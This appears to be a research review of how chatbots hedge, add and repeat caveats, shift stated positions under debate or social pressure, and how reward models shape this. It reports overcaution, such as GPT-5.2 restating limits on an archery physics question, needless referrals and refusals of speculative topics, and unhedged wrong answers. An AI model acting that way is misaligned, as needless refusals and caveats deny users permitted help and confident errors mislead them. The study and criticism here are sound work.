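A conversation can also influence a model too much. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%.

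Changing one's mind after a debate can be reasonable, especially about a moral dilemma. The researchers also chose topics on which models from different companies often disagree, so the positions were probably easier to shift than most. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases when the other model supplied relevant facts, and in 64.4% when it mentioned that high-status people held the opposite view. Such support may count for something, but it is odd and worrying that it worked nearly as well as facts. In CarryOnBench, by contrast, reasons worked much better than pressure.

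Models also changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions after reading long political texts. The effect was smaller when models researched the same topics themselves (10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5), perhaps because their research notes contained only short excerpts.

In a small follow-up, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Given a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 had changed its answer 90% of the time, and it still did so after the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. The general outlook of a text may therefore matter more than any particular claim in it. But the researchers chose which sentences to blank out by similarity of meaning, so the remaining ones could still have contained relevant arguments.

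Accepting something for the purposes of a conversation should have narrower effects than this. When the host says her six guests have no allergies, the assistant should treat nuts as safe for those six people and leave its other views about allergies unchanged. If her statement mainly makes the whole conversation seem low-risk, the assistant will drop its warning about walnuts, which looks like good tracking. But it may then also say nothing when she mentions that a neighbour is coming, even though the neighbour's allergies are unknown.

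## How often models hedge and repeat themselves

Chatbots hedge few of their factual answers, including the wrong ones, but they attach warnings to nearly all their answers on some subjects. These counts only partly support their reputation for hedging. There is less evidence on how often they repeat a qualification later in the same conversation.

### Hedges on wrong answers

For *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one that left out what it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

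About a third of the time, the models responded to an incomplete question by asking for the missing detail or declining to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong in 52.0% of cases, compared with 39.1% for complete questions.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). For every 100 answers, that works out roughly as follows.

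| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 11 | 33 |
| Right answers | 6 | 50 |

So a hedge carries some information, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong and only 40% of the others. To measure how much, the researchers used a statistic called AUROC. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the wrong one is the more hedged of the two, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If answers are simply hedged or not, the formula reduces to

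½ + ½ × (0.247 − 0.111) ≈ 0.57

The researchers themselves report 0.56 because they also separated emphatic answers ("definitely") from plain ones. In about 70% of such pairs, either both answers contain a hedge or neither does, so the reader can't use hedging to tell them apart.

Hedging was not much better at revealing a guess. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, though the researchers searched for matching text and may have missed a few. "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" is more useful than "He may have been an Apache" because the user can see what the model assumed and correct it.

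The exact percentages should be treated with caution. The models were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge, but they agreed perfectly after rereading their definitions and scoring everything again. Results also varied by model. Gemma 4 left 60.8% of its errors unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5% unhedged.

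### Do people hedge more?

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The partner was either a model or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading. Relative to message length, the human persuaders used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models used more words like "absolutely" and "completely".

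These are older models that were told to persuade, so they had a reason to sound certain, though the human persuaders did too. The word list is also crude, because along with "maybe" and "probably" it includes "about", "should" and "would", which often express no doubt.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, so even at its lower rate, Claude would have produced about three and a half times as many hedging terms per question (4.9 ÷ 1.4). A user could therefore fairly say that Claude hedges more than a person does, even though it hedges less per hundred words.

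People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with someone else's view. Its features include hedging, acknowledging the other person's perspective, and stressing points of agreement. Someone who says "I may be missing something, but I think you owe her an apology" may be quite sure about the apology, so we shouldn't expect that kind of hedge to predict errors.

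Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied replies to Reddit users who had described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The replies' receptiveness had a correlation of 0.64 with common measures of social sycophancy, meaning excessive deference in tone. When the researchers had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive, the sycophancy scores rose, although 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Measures like these can therefore count politely worded disagreement as deference.

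Two hundred people then compared original replies with receptive rewrites. The rewrites gained 1.50 points on a seven-point quality scale over human comments, but only 0.13 over model answers. Each rewrite changed several features at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hedging. It does suggest that softening model answers further would help little, at least in this kind of advice. Softer wording also wouldn't stop the walnut warning from reopening a settled question.

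### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Hedges and safety disclaimers have to be counted separately. In the best-known count of disclaimers, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, drawn from what people search for online, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

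The trend is real but less smooth than those averages make it look. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about medication. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported an average disclaimer rate of 1.05% for 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of the other images, and the simple average across the four models from 2025 is about 10%.

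A statement counted as a disclaimer only if it said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor didn't count.

Hedging appears much more common when researchers count advice to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025, and 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3 took part in both studies. It never gave a disclaimer in answer to Sharma and colleagues' medical questions, but 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues' patients told them to see a professional, urgently or otherwise. The difference in questions may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from what each study counted. A third study, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning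 and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested models on low back pain, including newer ones such as ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. "Health disclaimers" appeared in 82.8% of the answers to text questions and 28% of the answers to questions with images.

So models have largely stopped stating that they are not doctors, but they still tell people to see one. Reis and colleagues found that these referrals are somewhat selective, since all four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases. Yet GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 also told most patients with low-urgency complaints to see a professional, even though the researchers' own scale defines such complaints as ones where online advice is enough to begin with. Some of those referrals look like needless qualifications.

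Reis and colleagues kept only questions from patients who had not yet consulted anyone in person about the complaint. This suited their purpose, but it excluded the patients for whom the advice "see a doctor" is most likely to be redundant. A patient who writes that she saw her GP this morning has already settled whether to see a doctor, at least until her symptoms change.

Sharma and colleagues propose studying whether a model that remembers a user's earlier messages will give fewer warnings over time. They see this as a possible danger and want a disclaimer in every medical answer. But whether fewer warnings would be bad depends on if the user had already dealt with the risk or merely sounded educated.

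### Too few hedges and too many warnings

The same chatbot can be overconfident in some answers and add too many caveats to others. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, five models left three quarters of their factual errors unhedged. Under the same settings, those models included a safety caveat in 90.8% of their answers to 50 harmless questions about hazards, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia.

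The researchers also asked the safety questions with a short introduction in which the user claimed some role. Answers included a caveat 94.4% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6% of the time when she claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. Neither figure differs reliably from the 90.8% for an anonymous user. This suggests that the subject of a question affects whether these models add a warning more than the user's stated expertise does. It isn't good evidence that models ignore what users tell them, because a good answer about bleach and ammonia can hardly avoid a warning, and being a physician doesn't show that somebody knows how to put out a grease fire.

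The two complaints are therefore often about different kinds of qualification. A hedge on a factual answer should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong, while a safety caveat should depend on what the user might do and what she already knows. A model can be bad at hedging factual answers and also add too many safety caveats. Both habits may be related to how reward models score expressions of uncertainty.

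Both complaints can also be true of hedges alone, for reasons of arithmetic. Sadi and colleagues' questions were hard, and the models got 44% of their answers wrong. Suppose a user asks easier questions, so that the model gets 95% right, and suppose it still hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Hedged | Not hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong answers | 12 | 38 |
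| 950 right answers | 105 | 845 |

Nine out of ten hedges now accompany right answers, so the user will reasonably find them tiresome, yet three quarters of the errors still come without a hedge. Real hedging rates would probably change with easier questions, and a hedge on a right answer isn't always needless, because the model may have had good grounds for doubt. Even so, as with clarification questions, changing the overall rate would only reduce one fault and worsen the other.

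### Repeating the same moves

All the counts so far come from single answers or ignore the order of a conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured what carries over from one reply to the next. They trained a program to recognise ten tactics that people use when supporting someone in distress, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice. The stickiness of a tactic is the probability that it appears in a reply, given that it appeared in the supporter's previous reply:

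P(tactic in reply *t* | tactic in reply *t* − 1)

Suppose an assistant gives five replies to someone who has fallen out with her sister, and all but the fourth contain advice. Of the four replies with advice, the first three are followed by another reply. The next reply also contains advice after the first and second, but not after the third, so the stickiness of advice is 2/3.

The average was 0.27 for human supporters, 0.50 for Llama 2 70B, 0.52 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4. The models therefore reused their tactics about twice as often as people did.

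High stickiness doesn't by itself mean that one reply influences the next. If an assistant gave advice in a random 80% of its replies, the stickiness of advice would be 0.8, and the models did give advice in 64% to 89% of their replies, depending on the model. Testing for influence requires comparing stickiness with how often a tactic appears when the previous reply did *not* contain it. In the example, one reply lacks advice and the next one has it, so advice is, if anything, more likely after a reply without it. Zhan and colleagues compared the two rates and found a large gap for the models but only a small one for people. So the models overuse certain tactics and also tend to repeat a tactic they have just used.

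The comparison with people is rougher than it looks. The human conversations came from a different collection, and there were only 50 of them, compared with 322 for the models. The users may also have wanted different things, since some people want advice in every reply. Longer replies have room for more tactics, which raises stickiness even when habits are the same. All three models are several generations old.

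Zhan and colleagues counted supportive tactics, not caveats. Models could repeat warnings in the same way, though, and two of the findings would matter for counting them. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost identical scores to people and models (0.87 and 0.86), so it missed the repetition entirely. Counts of shared word pairs did show a difference between people and models. But a researcher looking for repeated warnings would have to label what each sentence does, because "check with your guests" and "make sure nobody has an allergy" share hardly any words.

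Second, users whose conversations had stickier tactics were somewhat less willing to come back (correlation −0.29). Repetition may have put them off, or the conversations may have been going badly for other reasons.

The researchers also trained small models to vary their tactics, using a reward that combined an empathy score with a bonus for using a different mix of tactics from the previous reply. In a model with 4 billion parameters, stickiness fell by 26.3%, and the replies were also judged more empathetic. So the habit can change, but the same reward would be a poor way to reduce needless warnings. It would teach a model to drop a warning because it had just given one, even if the user had ignored it and was about to serve the walnuts to someone with an allergy.

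The persuasion experiment offers a second, weaker comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted repetitive features of syntax and rhetoric in each quiz taker's chats and found an average of 3.12 for human persuaders, 5.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.74 for DeepSeek. But the persuading models wrote several times as much text as the humans, and Liu and colleagues didn't adjust the counts for length. They also measured the share of a persuader's words that had already appeared in earlier messages, which was 43.4% for humans, 44.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49.7% for DeepSeek.

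### Can models judge how much an answer hedges?

Researchers increasingly use models for this sort of labelling, so it matters how easily the models' verdicts change. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges on several tasks, including deciding how much another model hedged when answering a political question. The study doesn't measure how much the judges themselves hedge.

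Each judge gave a verdict on hedging, as either a binary label (hedged or not hedged) or a score from 1 to 5. A challenger then disputed the verdict for up to ten turns. The table shows how often the verdict changed. On the five-point scale, a change generally means a move of at least two points.

| Challenge | Hedged or not (% changed) | Scale of 1 to 5 (% changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the judge is sure | 11.9 | 12.9 |
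| A counterargument | 30.1 | 11.3 |
| The supposed view of an expert | 39.1 | 16.1 |
| The supposed views of three reviewers | 54.0 | 31.6 |
| A mixture of the above | 48.4 | 30.6 |
| Arguments that another model adapts to the judge's replies | 64.0 | 71.9 |

The last row is somewhat inflated, because three models took turns as the persuader and a verdict counted as changed if any of them succeeded. Among the judges, GPT-5.2 kept its verdict on the simple hedged-or-not question 88.5% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 12.5%.

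When the researchers repeated the question without arguing, the verdicts on hedging changed 0.1% of the time or less. Most studies ask a judge only once and never argue with it, so this instability needn't make their counts unreliable. But a consistent verdict isn't necessarily well-founded. The direction of the changes is also a reason for caution, because 87.5% of those on the hedged-or-not question were towards "hedged", while 72% of those on the five-point scale were towards less hedging. The judges saw the same kind of answers both times, so the verdicts seem to depend a good deal on how the question is put. The study had no agreed standard for how much these answers hedged, so the verdicts can't be checked against a correct answer.

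The instructions for the five-point scale tell the judge to rate each response without considering the earlier conversation, so a caveat that the user dealt with three turns ago gets the same score as one she has never heard. This is a sensible way to measure how non-committal an answer sounds, but the scores can't show whether a caveat is redundant.

Other measures also don't count how often a model repeats a caveat after the conversation has settled the point. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts needless repetition, but only within a single answer. Stickiness spans several replies but doesn't account for what the user has said between them. CarryOnBench's redundancy score covers useful information rather than caveats.

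Such a count wouldn't be hard to make. Researchers could adapt the walnut experiment to patients' questions like those Reis and colleagues used. After the model's first answer, the patient would ask how to manage her symptoms at home, with or without adding that her doctor had examined her and found nothing serious. Since the models sent nearly everyone to a professional the first time, many referrals could disappear from the second answer.

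## What users, developers and lawmakers say about caveats

Most complaints about needless caveats come from people who describe their own chats and don't count how often the caveats appear. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but some help explain it, and OpenAI has changed its models in response to similar feedback.

### Caveats that seem automatic

In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats or small disagreements to claims that need neither. Sometimes, he writes, the answer is just yes or no. In his example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected a claim as literally stated but added that "a weaker version of it is plausible". He sees such language constantly and thinks it has little to do with whether the claim is true. He guesses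 that the models may be avoiding flattery, imitating the way knowledgeable people talk, or repeating something that training rewarded.

Horn posted this on 20 November 2026, so it concerns recent models. But the post is short and leaves out the claim that Opus was assessing, so readers can't judge whether the qualification was needed. Some claims are wrong as stated but right in a weaker form. For example, "Walnuts keep for a year" is wrong about shelled walnuts in a warm cupboard but about right for walnuts in a freezer. To show that the phrase is a habit, someone would have to give the model true claims and false ones, and compare how often the model uses it in response to each. Horn also doesn't say whether he and the model had already agreed on anything, so his complaint is about unnecessary qualifications in general, not repeated ones.

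Another case is more like the walnut warning. A user asked Claude how astrology works, and Claude explained it but added a section on why it doesn't work. The user said they weren't interested in Claude's opinion on that, and Claude dropped it. At the end of the conversation, the user asked which explanations for one scientist's belief in astrology were most likely to be real. Claude then said that the planetary mechanism is wrong, but this time that was part of answering the question.

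Claude could therefore leave out a caveat when told to, and apparently kept leaving it out while it was irrelevant. This is a weaker ability than keeping track of what a conversation has settled, because the user had to notice the caveat and object to it. The dinner host could also write "stop mentioning allergies", but she had already given the assistant a reason to stop.

The astrology user was responding to someone who reported that Claude would refuse to continue when a discussion moved from mainstream science to speculative ideas, yet might answer the same question in a new chat. If this is accurate, the earlier conversation had made Claude more cautious about a question it was otherwise willing to answer. The astrology user tried a similar change of subject, and Claude did not refuse. Claude suggested that the results differed because the two people had approached the subject differently,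 but this was a guess, since it had no record of the other person's chats.

Claude can also assume too much common ground. One user complains that when a person reviews a report and asks for a corrected version, Claude tends to write it for someone who has read the old one. For example, Claude may write in a heading that the cause of a problem was "misstated", although a new reader has never seen the earlier statement. Claude has kept track of its conversation with the reviewer, but it writes as if the report's readers had taken part in it. Similarly, if the dinner host asked for a recipe card to give to her guests, the title "Walnut salad (allergy warning removed)" would make sense only to her.

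### What the user sees and what the model receives

In *Conversational common ground*, the linguist Liberman (2026) writes that many news stories said the US government had agreed to let Anthropic release its model Fable 5, but his Claude app still opened conversations with a notice that the model was unavailable. He asked when that would change, and Claude Sonnet 5 interpreted the question as being about Fable, the video game.

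Liberman found this odd because he had typed his question directly below the notice and had never discussed games with Claude. Google News also listed hundreds of stories about the model and none about the game. With a colleague sitting next to him who could also see the notice, he could have assumed they were talking about the model. When he made the question more specific, Claude gave a relevant answer.

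The first commenter strongly suspected that Claude had never received the notice, which on this explanation was only part of the app's interface. Claude would have had just the user's question, what it had learned in training (which usually stops some months before release) and Anthropic's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The commenter thought Anthropic should have put the notice in the system prompt. Liberman's post doesn't settle whether this explanation is right. If it is, Claude didn't lose track of the notice, because it never received it.

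In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes other differences between what users see and what models receive. Together with the notice, they look like this:

| Item | Does the user see it? | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| A notice in the app | Yes | Only if the developer adds it to the input |
| The developer's instructions | Usually not | Yes |
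| The model's hidden reasoning | At most as a summary | Yes, while it writes the answer |
| The early part of a very long chat | Yes | Perhaps not, because ChatGPT leaves some of it out |

A caveat that looks careless to the user could come from the developer's instructions or from limits on how much of the chat the model can see. The developer of a cooking app might tell the model to mention allergens with every recipe. OpenAI's rules give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, so the model could keep track of what a host said about her guests' allergies and still repeat the warning. In a very long chat, ChatGPT might have left out her statement. It tries to keep the newest and most relevant material, but the user may not know what it has dropped.

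Hidden reasoning might also explain some irrelevant distinctions. Suppose a model considers in its hidden reasoning whether the host wants candied walnuts. It might then tell her that toasting isn't the same as candying, even though she never mentioned candying. This is speculation, but researchers who can read a model's reasoning could check it.

These differences matter when people use a complaint as evidence. In an experiment run through a developer's interface, the researcher usually knows what conversation the model received. A screenshot from an app doesn't show the system prompt or stored memories, and it may omit earlier messages.

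### How many users could find an example

Even accurate complaints are weak evidence of how common a fault is. Suppose a model adds a needless caveat to 1% of its answers, at random. Someone who gets 200 answers a month then has an 87% chance of seeing at least one that month. At 10%, the chance is nearly 100%. Most regular users could post a genuine example in either case, although the fault is ten times as common in the second.

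People also have little reason to post about a warning that didn't appear. If an assistant mentions allergies once and then drops the subject, the host probably won't notice that it handled this well. She also won't notice that a caveat she needed is missing, at least until something goes wrong.

The number of people agreeing can also be misleading. Two comments under Liberman's post say that Claude had the context in the thread. They are identical and were posted in the same minute under different names, so they hardly count as two independent opinions.

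Researchers can still use complaints to find things to test. They could easily search for Horn's phrase in a large collection of answers, and ask Liberman's question with and without the notice in the input. Complaints would be more useful if people posted the whole conversation, named the model and said whether the same thing happened when they retried.

### OpenAI's promise of fewer caveats

Developers see far more complaints than outsiders do. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). Users had said GPT-5.2 Instant could be overly cautious or preachy and sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats, and fewer moralising introductions.

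Its main example is a request for help with "trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 offered to explain the physics but not to help anyone hit a real target at long range. It repeated this limit at least five more times in the same answer. At the end it asked whether the request was for a game, a story, physics lessons or real archery, though it said it could give a safe version in any case.

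GPT-5.3 instead asked for details such as the bow's draw weight and the arrow's mass, and gave a sample calculation. Both models gave the same basic formula for an arrow's range, so the older model had added warnings to an answer that was partly ordinary school physics.

In another example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 began by assuring the user that "you're not broken", though nobody had suggested otherwise. OpenAI presents the absence of this line from GPT-5.3's answer as an improvement. But GPT-5.3 still denied the same unmade accusation three times, in gentler wording. It began by saying that people's trouble with dating there usually isn't due to something being wrong with them, and later added that the user might not be the problem and that this was "Not a personal failure."

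That answer also mentions that the user is about to move to New York, although the only message shown is the question about San Francisco. The model may have drawn on a stored memory or an earlier chat, or it may have made up the move. Readers comparing the two answers can't tell which, so they can't tell whether the reassurance responded to something the user had said before.

OpenAI reports that factual errors fell by 26.8% on questions in fields such as medicine and law when the model could search the web, but it gives no such figure for caveats. Each example is a reply to a single message, so none tests whether GPT-5.3 stops repeating a caveat once the user has dealt with it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety measures were largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI apparently thought it could remove many caveats without changing its general approach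 to safety.

Later updates have focused on other aspects of style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a change to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March that reduced teasers such as "If you want…", which appears in several sample answers OpenAI had published 13 days earlier. A May update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to produce fewer overlong answers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of such notices, includes a 29 October update meant to make GPT-6's answers more concise and less flattering. For Plus and Pro subscribers, that update affected only the model they get after reaching their message limit.

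None of these three notices mentions caveats. Shorter answers may contain fewer caveats, but a model could also shorten the walnut answer by keeping the allergy warning and cutting the advice on how to tell when the nuts are done.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to setting a rule for repeated caveats. If a conversation seems to be going against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should say so briefly. Once the user understands the concern, "the assistant should respect the user's decision" and should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

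In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that the Earth is flat and insists on it after the assistant mentions the scientific consensus. In the recommended reply, the assistant says that scientists disagree with the user but that it isn't there to persuade anyone. The user and the assistant haven't settled the shape of the Earth, since neither accepts the other's view. But both know that they disagree, and OpenAI evidently sees no need to argue the point again with someone who isn't interested.

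In another example, a frustrated user no longer wants to hear both sides, and the assistant agrees to leave out the other side for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI also tells its models to lean towards assuming that earlier context still matters when they can't tell a follow-up question from a change of subject. This guidance is about instructions, but if it also applies to facts, the host's statement about her guests should still count when she moves on to toasting times.

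Context can also be a reason to add a caveat. A user who is fed up with her job says she is quitting tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. She told the assistant earlier that she is saving for a home. OpenAI wants the assistant to mention the home before drafting the letter. That seems reasonable the first time, though some users would be annoyed by the delay. If she replies that she has thought about her savings, the rule about respecting decisions should apply, and a second reminder would be much like the walnut warning.

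The Spec's example on hedging is about why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states a motive as fact and one that calls everything speculation. It prefers an answer that gives the reported reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them. If the model is unsure of a detail that the answer doesn't need, it should leave the detail out, which is often better than hedging. Developers could also apply this to caveats that depend on such details.

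OpenAI has since rewritten its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Most of the detailed style rules are gone, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on what users prefer.

The new version includes several new pages on context, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to his summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, and should do this silently or naturally where possible. If the model adjusted silently, the host would not see the warning, but she would also have no sign that the assistant remembered her guests.

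Mowshowitz also quotes a passage on users who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model may mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". As with the older rule, the user hears the concern and then decides.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists "adding needless caveats" among the familiar failures of an overcautious model. It also allows users discussing personal troubles to ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. That condition is sensible, because a new sign of risk would reopen the question of whether to suggest help.

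These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The 2025 version contained the same admission. Complaints like Horn's are therefore compatible with the rules, and suggest that the companies haven't fully succeeded in training models to follow those rules.

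### Laws that require reminders

Some lawmakers want chatbots to repeat a point that most users already know. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (but not more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a narrower reminder rule. If a companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the company must disclose that it is an AI. The company must repeat this every three hours only for users it knows to be minors, and those reminders must also suggest taking a break.

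Unlike the walnut warning, these reminders can conflict with what both sides of the conversation are treating as given, even when they tell the user nothing new. A user who role-plays with a companion chatbot may accept, for the purposes of the chat, that she is talking to her boyfriend, while knowing that he is a program. The best argument for a reminder is probably that after several hours she might start to act on the fiction, for example by turning down invitations from friends, and it would remind her of what she actually believes. Children may need this more than adults.

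The reminder could also hurt people. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else already knows it isn't human, and being told so may make her feel lonelier, especially if she was talking about loneliness. It may not make her less attached either, since people can become attached to something they know is a machine. A trial could settle much of this by giving the three-hourly reminder to a random half of willing adult users, in a place where the law doesn't require it, and comparing the two groups' loneliness and contact with friends some weeks later.

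These laws can't explain a caveat in every answer. A user who gets an answer every two minutes receives 90 answers in three hours, and the three-hourly rule requires only one reminder in that time. A company could also display the reminder as a notice in the app without changing the model's answers. This could cause the kind of confusion Liberman may have run into. If the notice was never sent to the model and the user replied, "Yes, I know, you keep telling me," the model would have no record of what she was referring to.

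## What preference training rewards

Preference training could give chatbots a habit of adding caveats if raters or reward models tend to favour answers that contain them. The evidence conflicts. Reward models usually give lower scores to short answers that express doubt, but in one recent experiment preference training made a model hedge much more. Even a small, constant reward for caveats can produce many needless ones.

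### What a fixed bonus would do

When developers train a model against a reward, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from the way it behaved before. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard result for the best trade-off between the two:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a possible answer. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. r(x,y) is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly training penalizes change from the starting model, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to 1.

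Training maximises the average reward minus β times the average of log(π/π₀), which measures how far the new model π has moved from the old model π₀. At the best trade-off, π*, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the formula.

Now suppose that an allergy warning earns a fixed bonus equal to β, and that answers with and without the warning otherwise earn the same. Training then multiplies the odds of a warning (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) by e, which is about 2.72. If the starting model warns 20% of the time when nobody has mentioned allergies, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, which is a rate of about 40%. If it warns 5% of the time when the host has settled the question, the rate rises to about 12.5%. Larger bonuses have these effects:

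| Bonus | Odds multiplied by | Warnings when allergies are unsettled (%) | Warnings when they are settled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| β | 2.7 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 3β | 20 | 83 | 51 |
| 5β | 148 | 97 | 89 |

In every row, the odds of a warning are 4.75 times as high in the unsettled conversation as in the settled one, so what the host said still affects the model's response whatever the bonus. With a bonus of 5β, though, the host would get a warning nearly every time, and it would look to her as if the model had forgotten about her guests.

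Even a slight preference for caveats among raters can produce a bonus of this size. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. A slight preference corresponds to a small difference in reward, but training then divides that difference by β.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic figure for a slight preference. In 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, when only one of the two answers had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. If caveats had the same advantage, their reward bonus would be ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. With β at 0.1, that would multiply the odds of a warning by 5.8, raising the two rates from 20% to about 59% and from 5% to about 24%.

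The calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal trade-off, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. It also treats each conversation separately, although a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding warnings about medicines could also increase warnings about walnuts. Most importantly, it assumes that the bonus is the same in every conversation. A reward model that took the host's earlier message into account could reward the first warning and penalize the repeated one.

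### Penalties for expressing doubt

There is good evidence that hedging lowers a response's reward. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain wordings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Since plain wordings also outscored confident ones, the reward model was not simply favouring confidence.

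The preference data behind this reward model are only slightly biased against doubtful wording, which appeared in 4.47% of the texts annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, the gap of 5.89 between the model's scores for plain and doubtful wordings would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated the annotators' preference for plain wording, though it was scoring isolated phrases that may have been unlike its training texts.

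In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example conversations used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, while the version trained on human preferences used more confident phrases. These models are old, but preference training has continued to penalize doubtful phrases in newer ones.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, the one Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones. They began some answers to maths and general knowledge questions with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model that can identify the right answer should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five instead ranked plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by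 an average of 22.6%.

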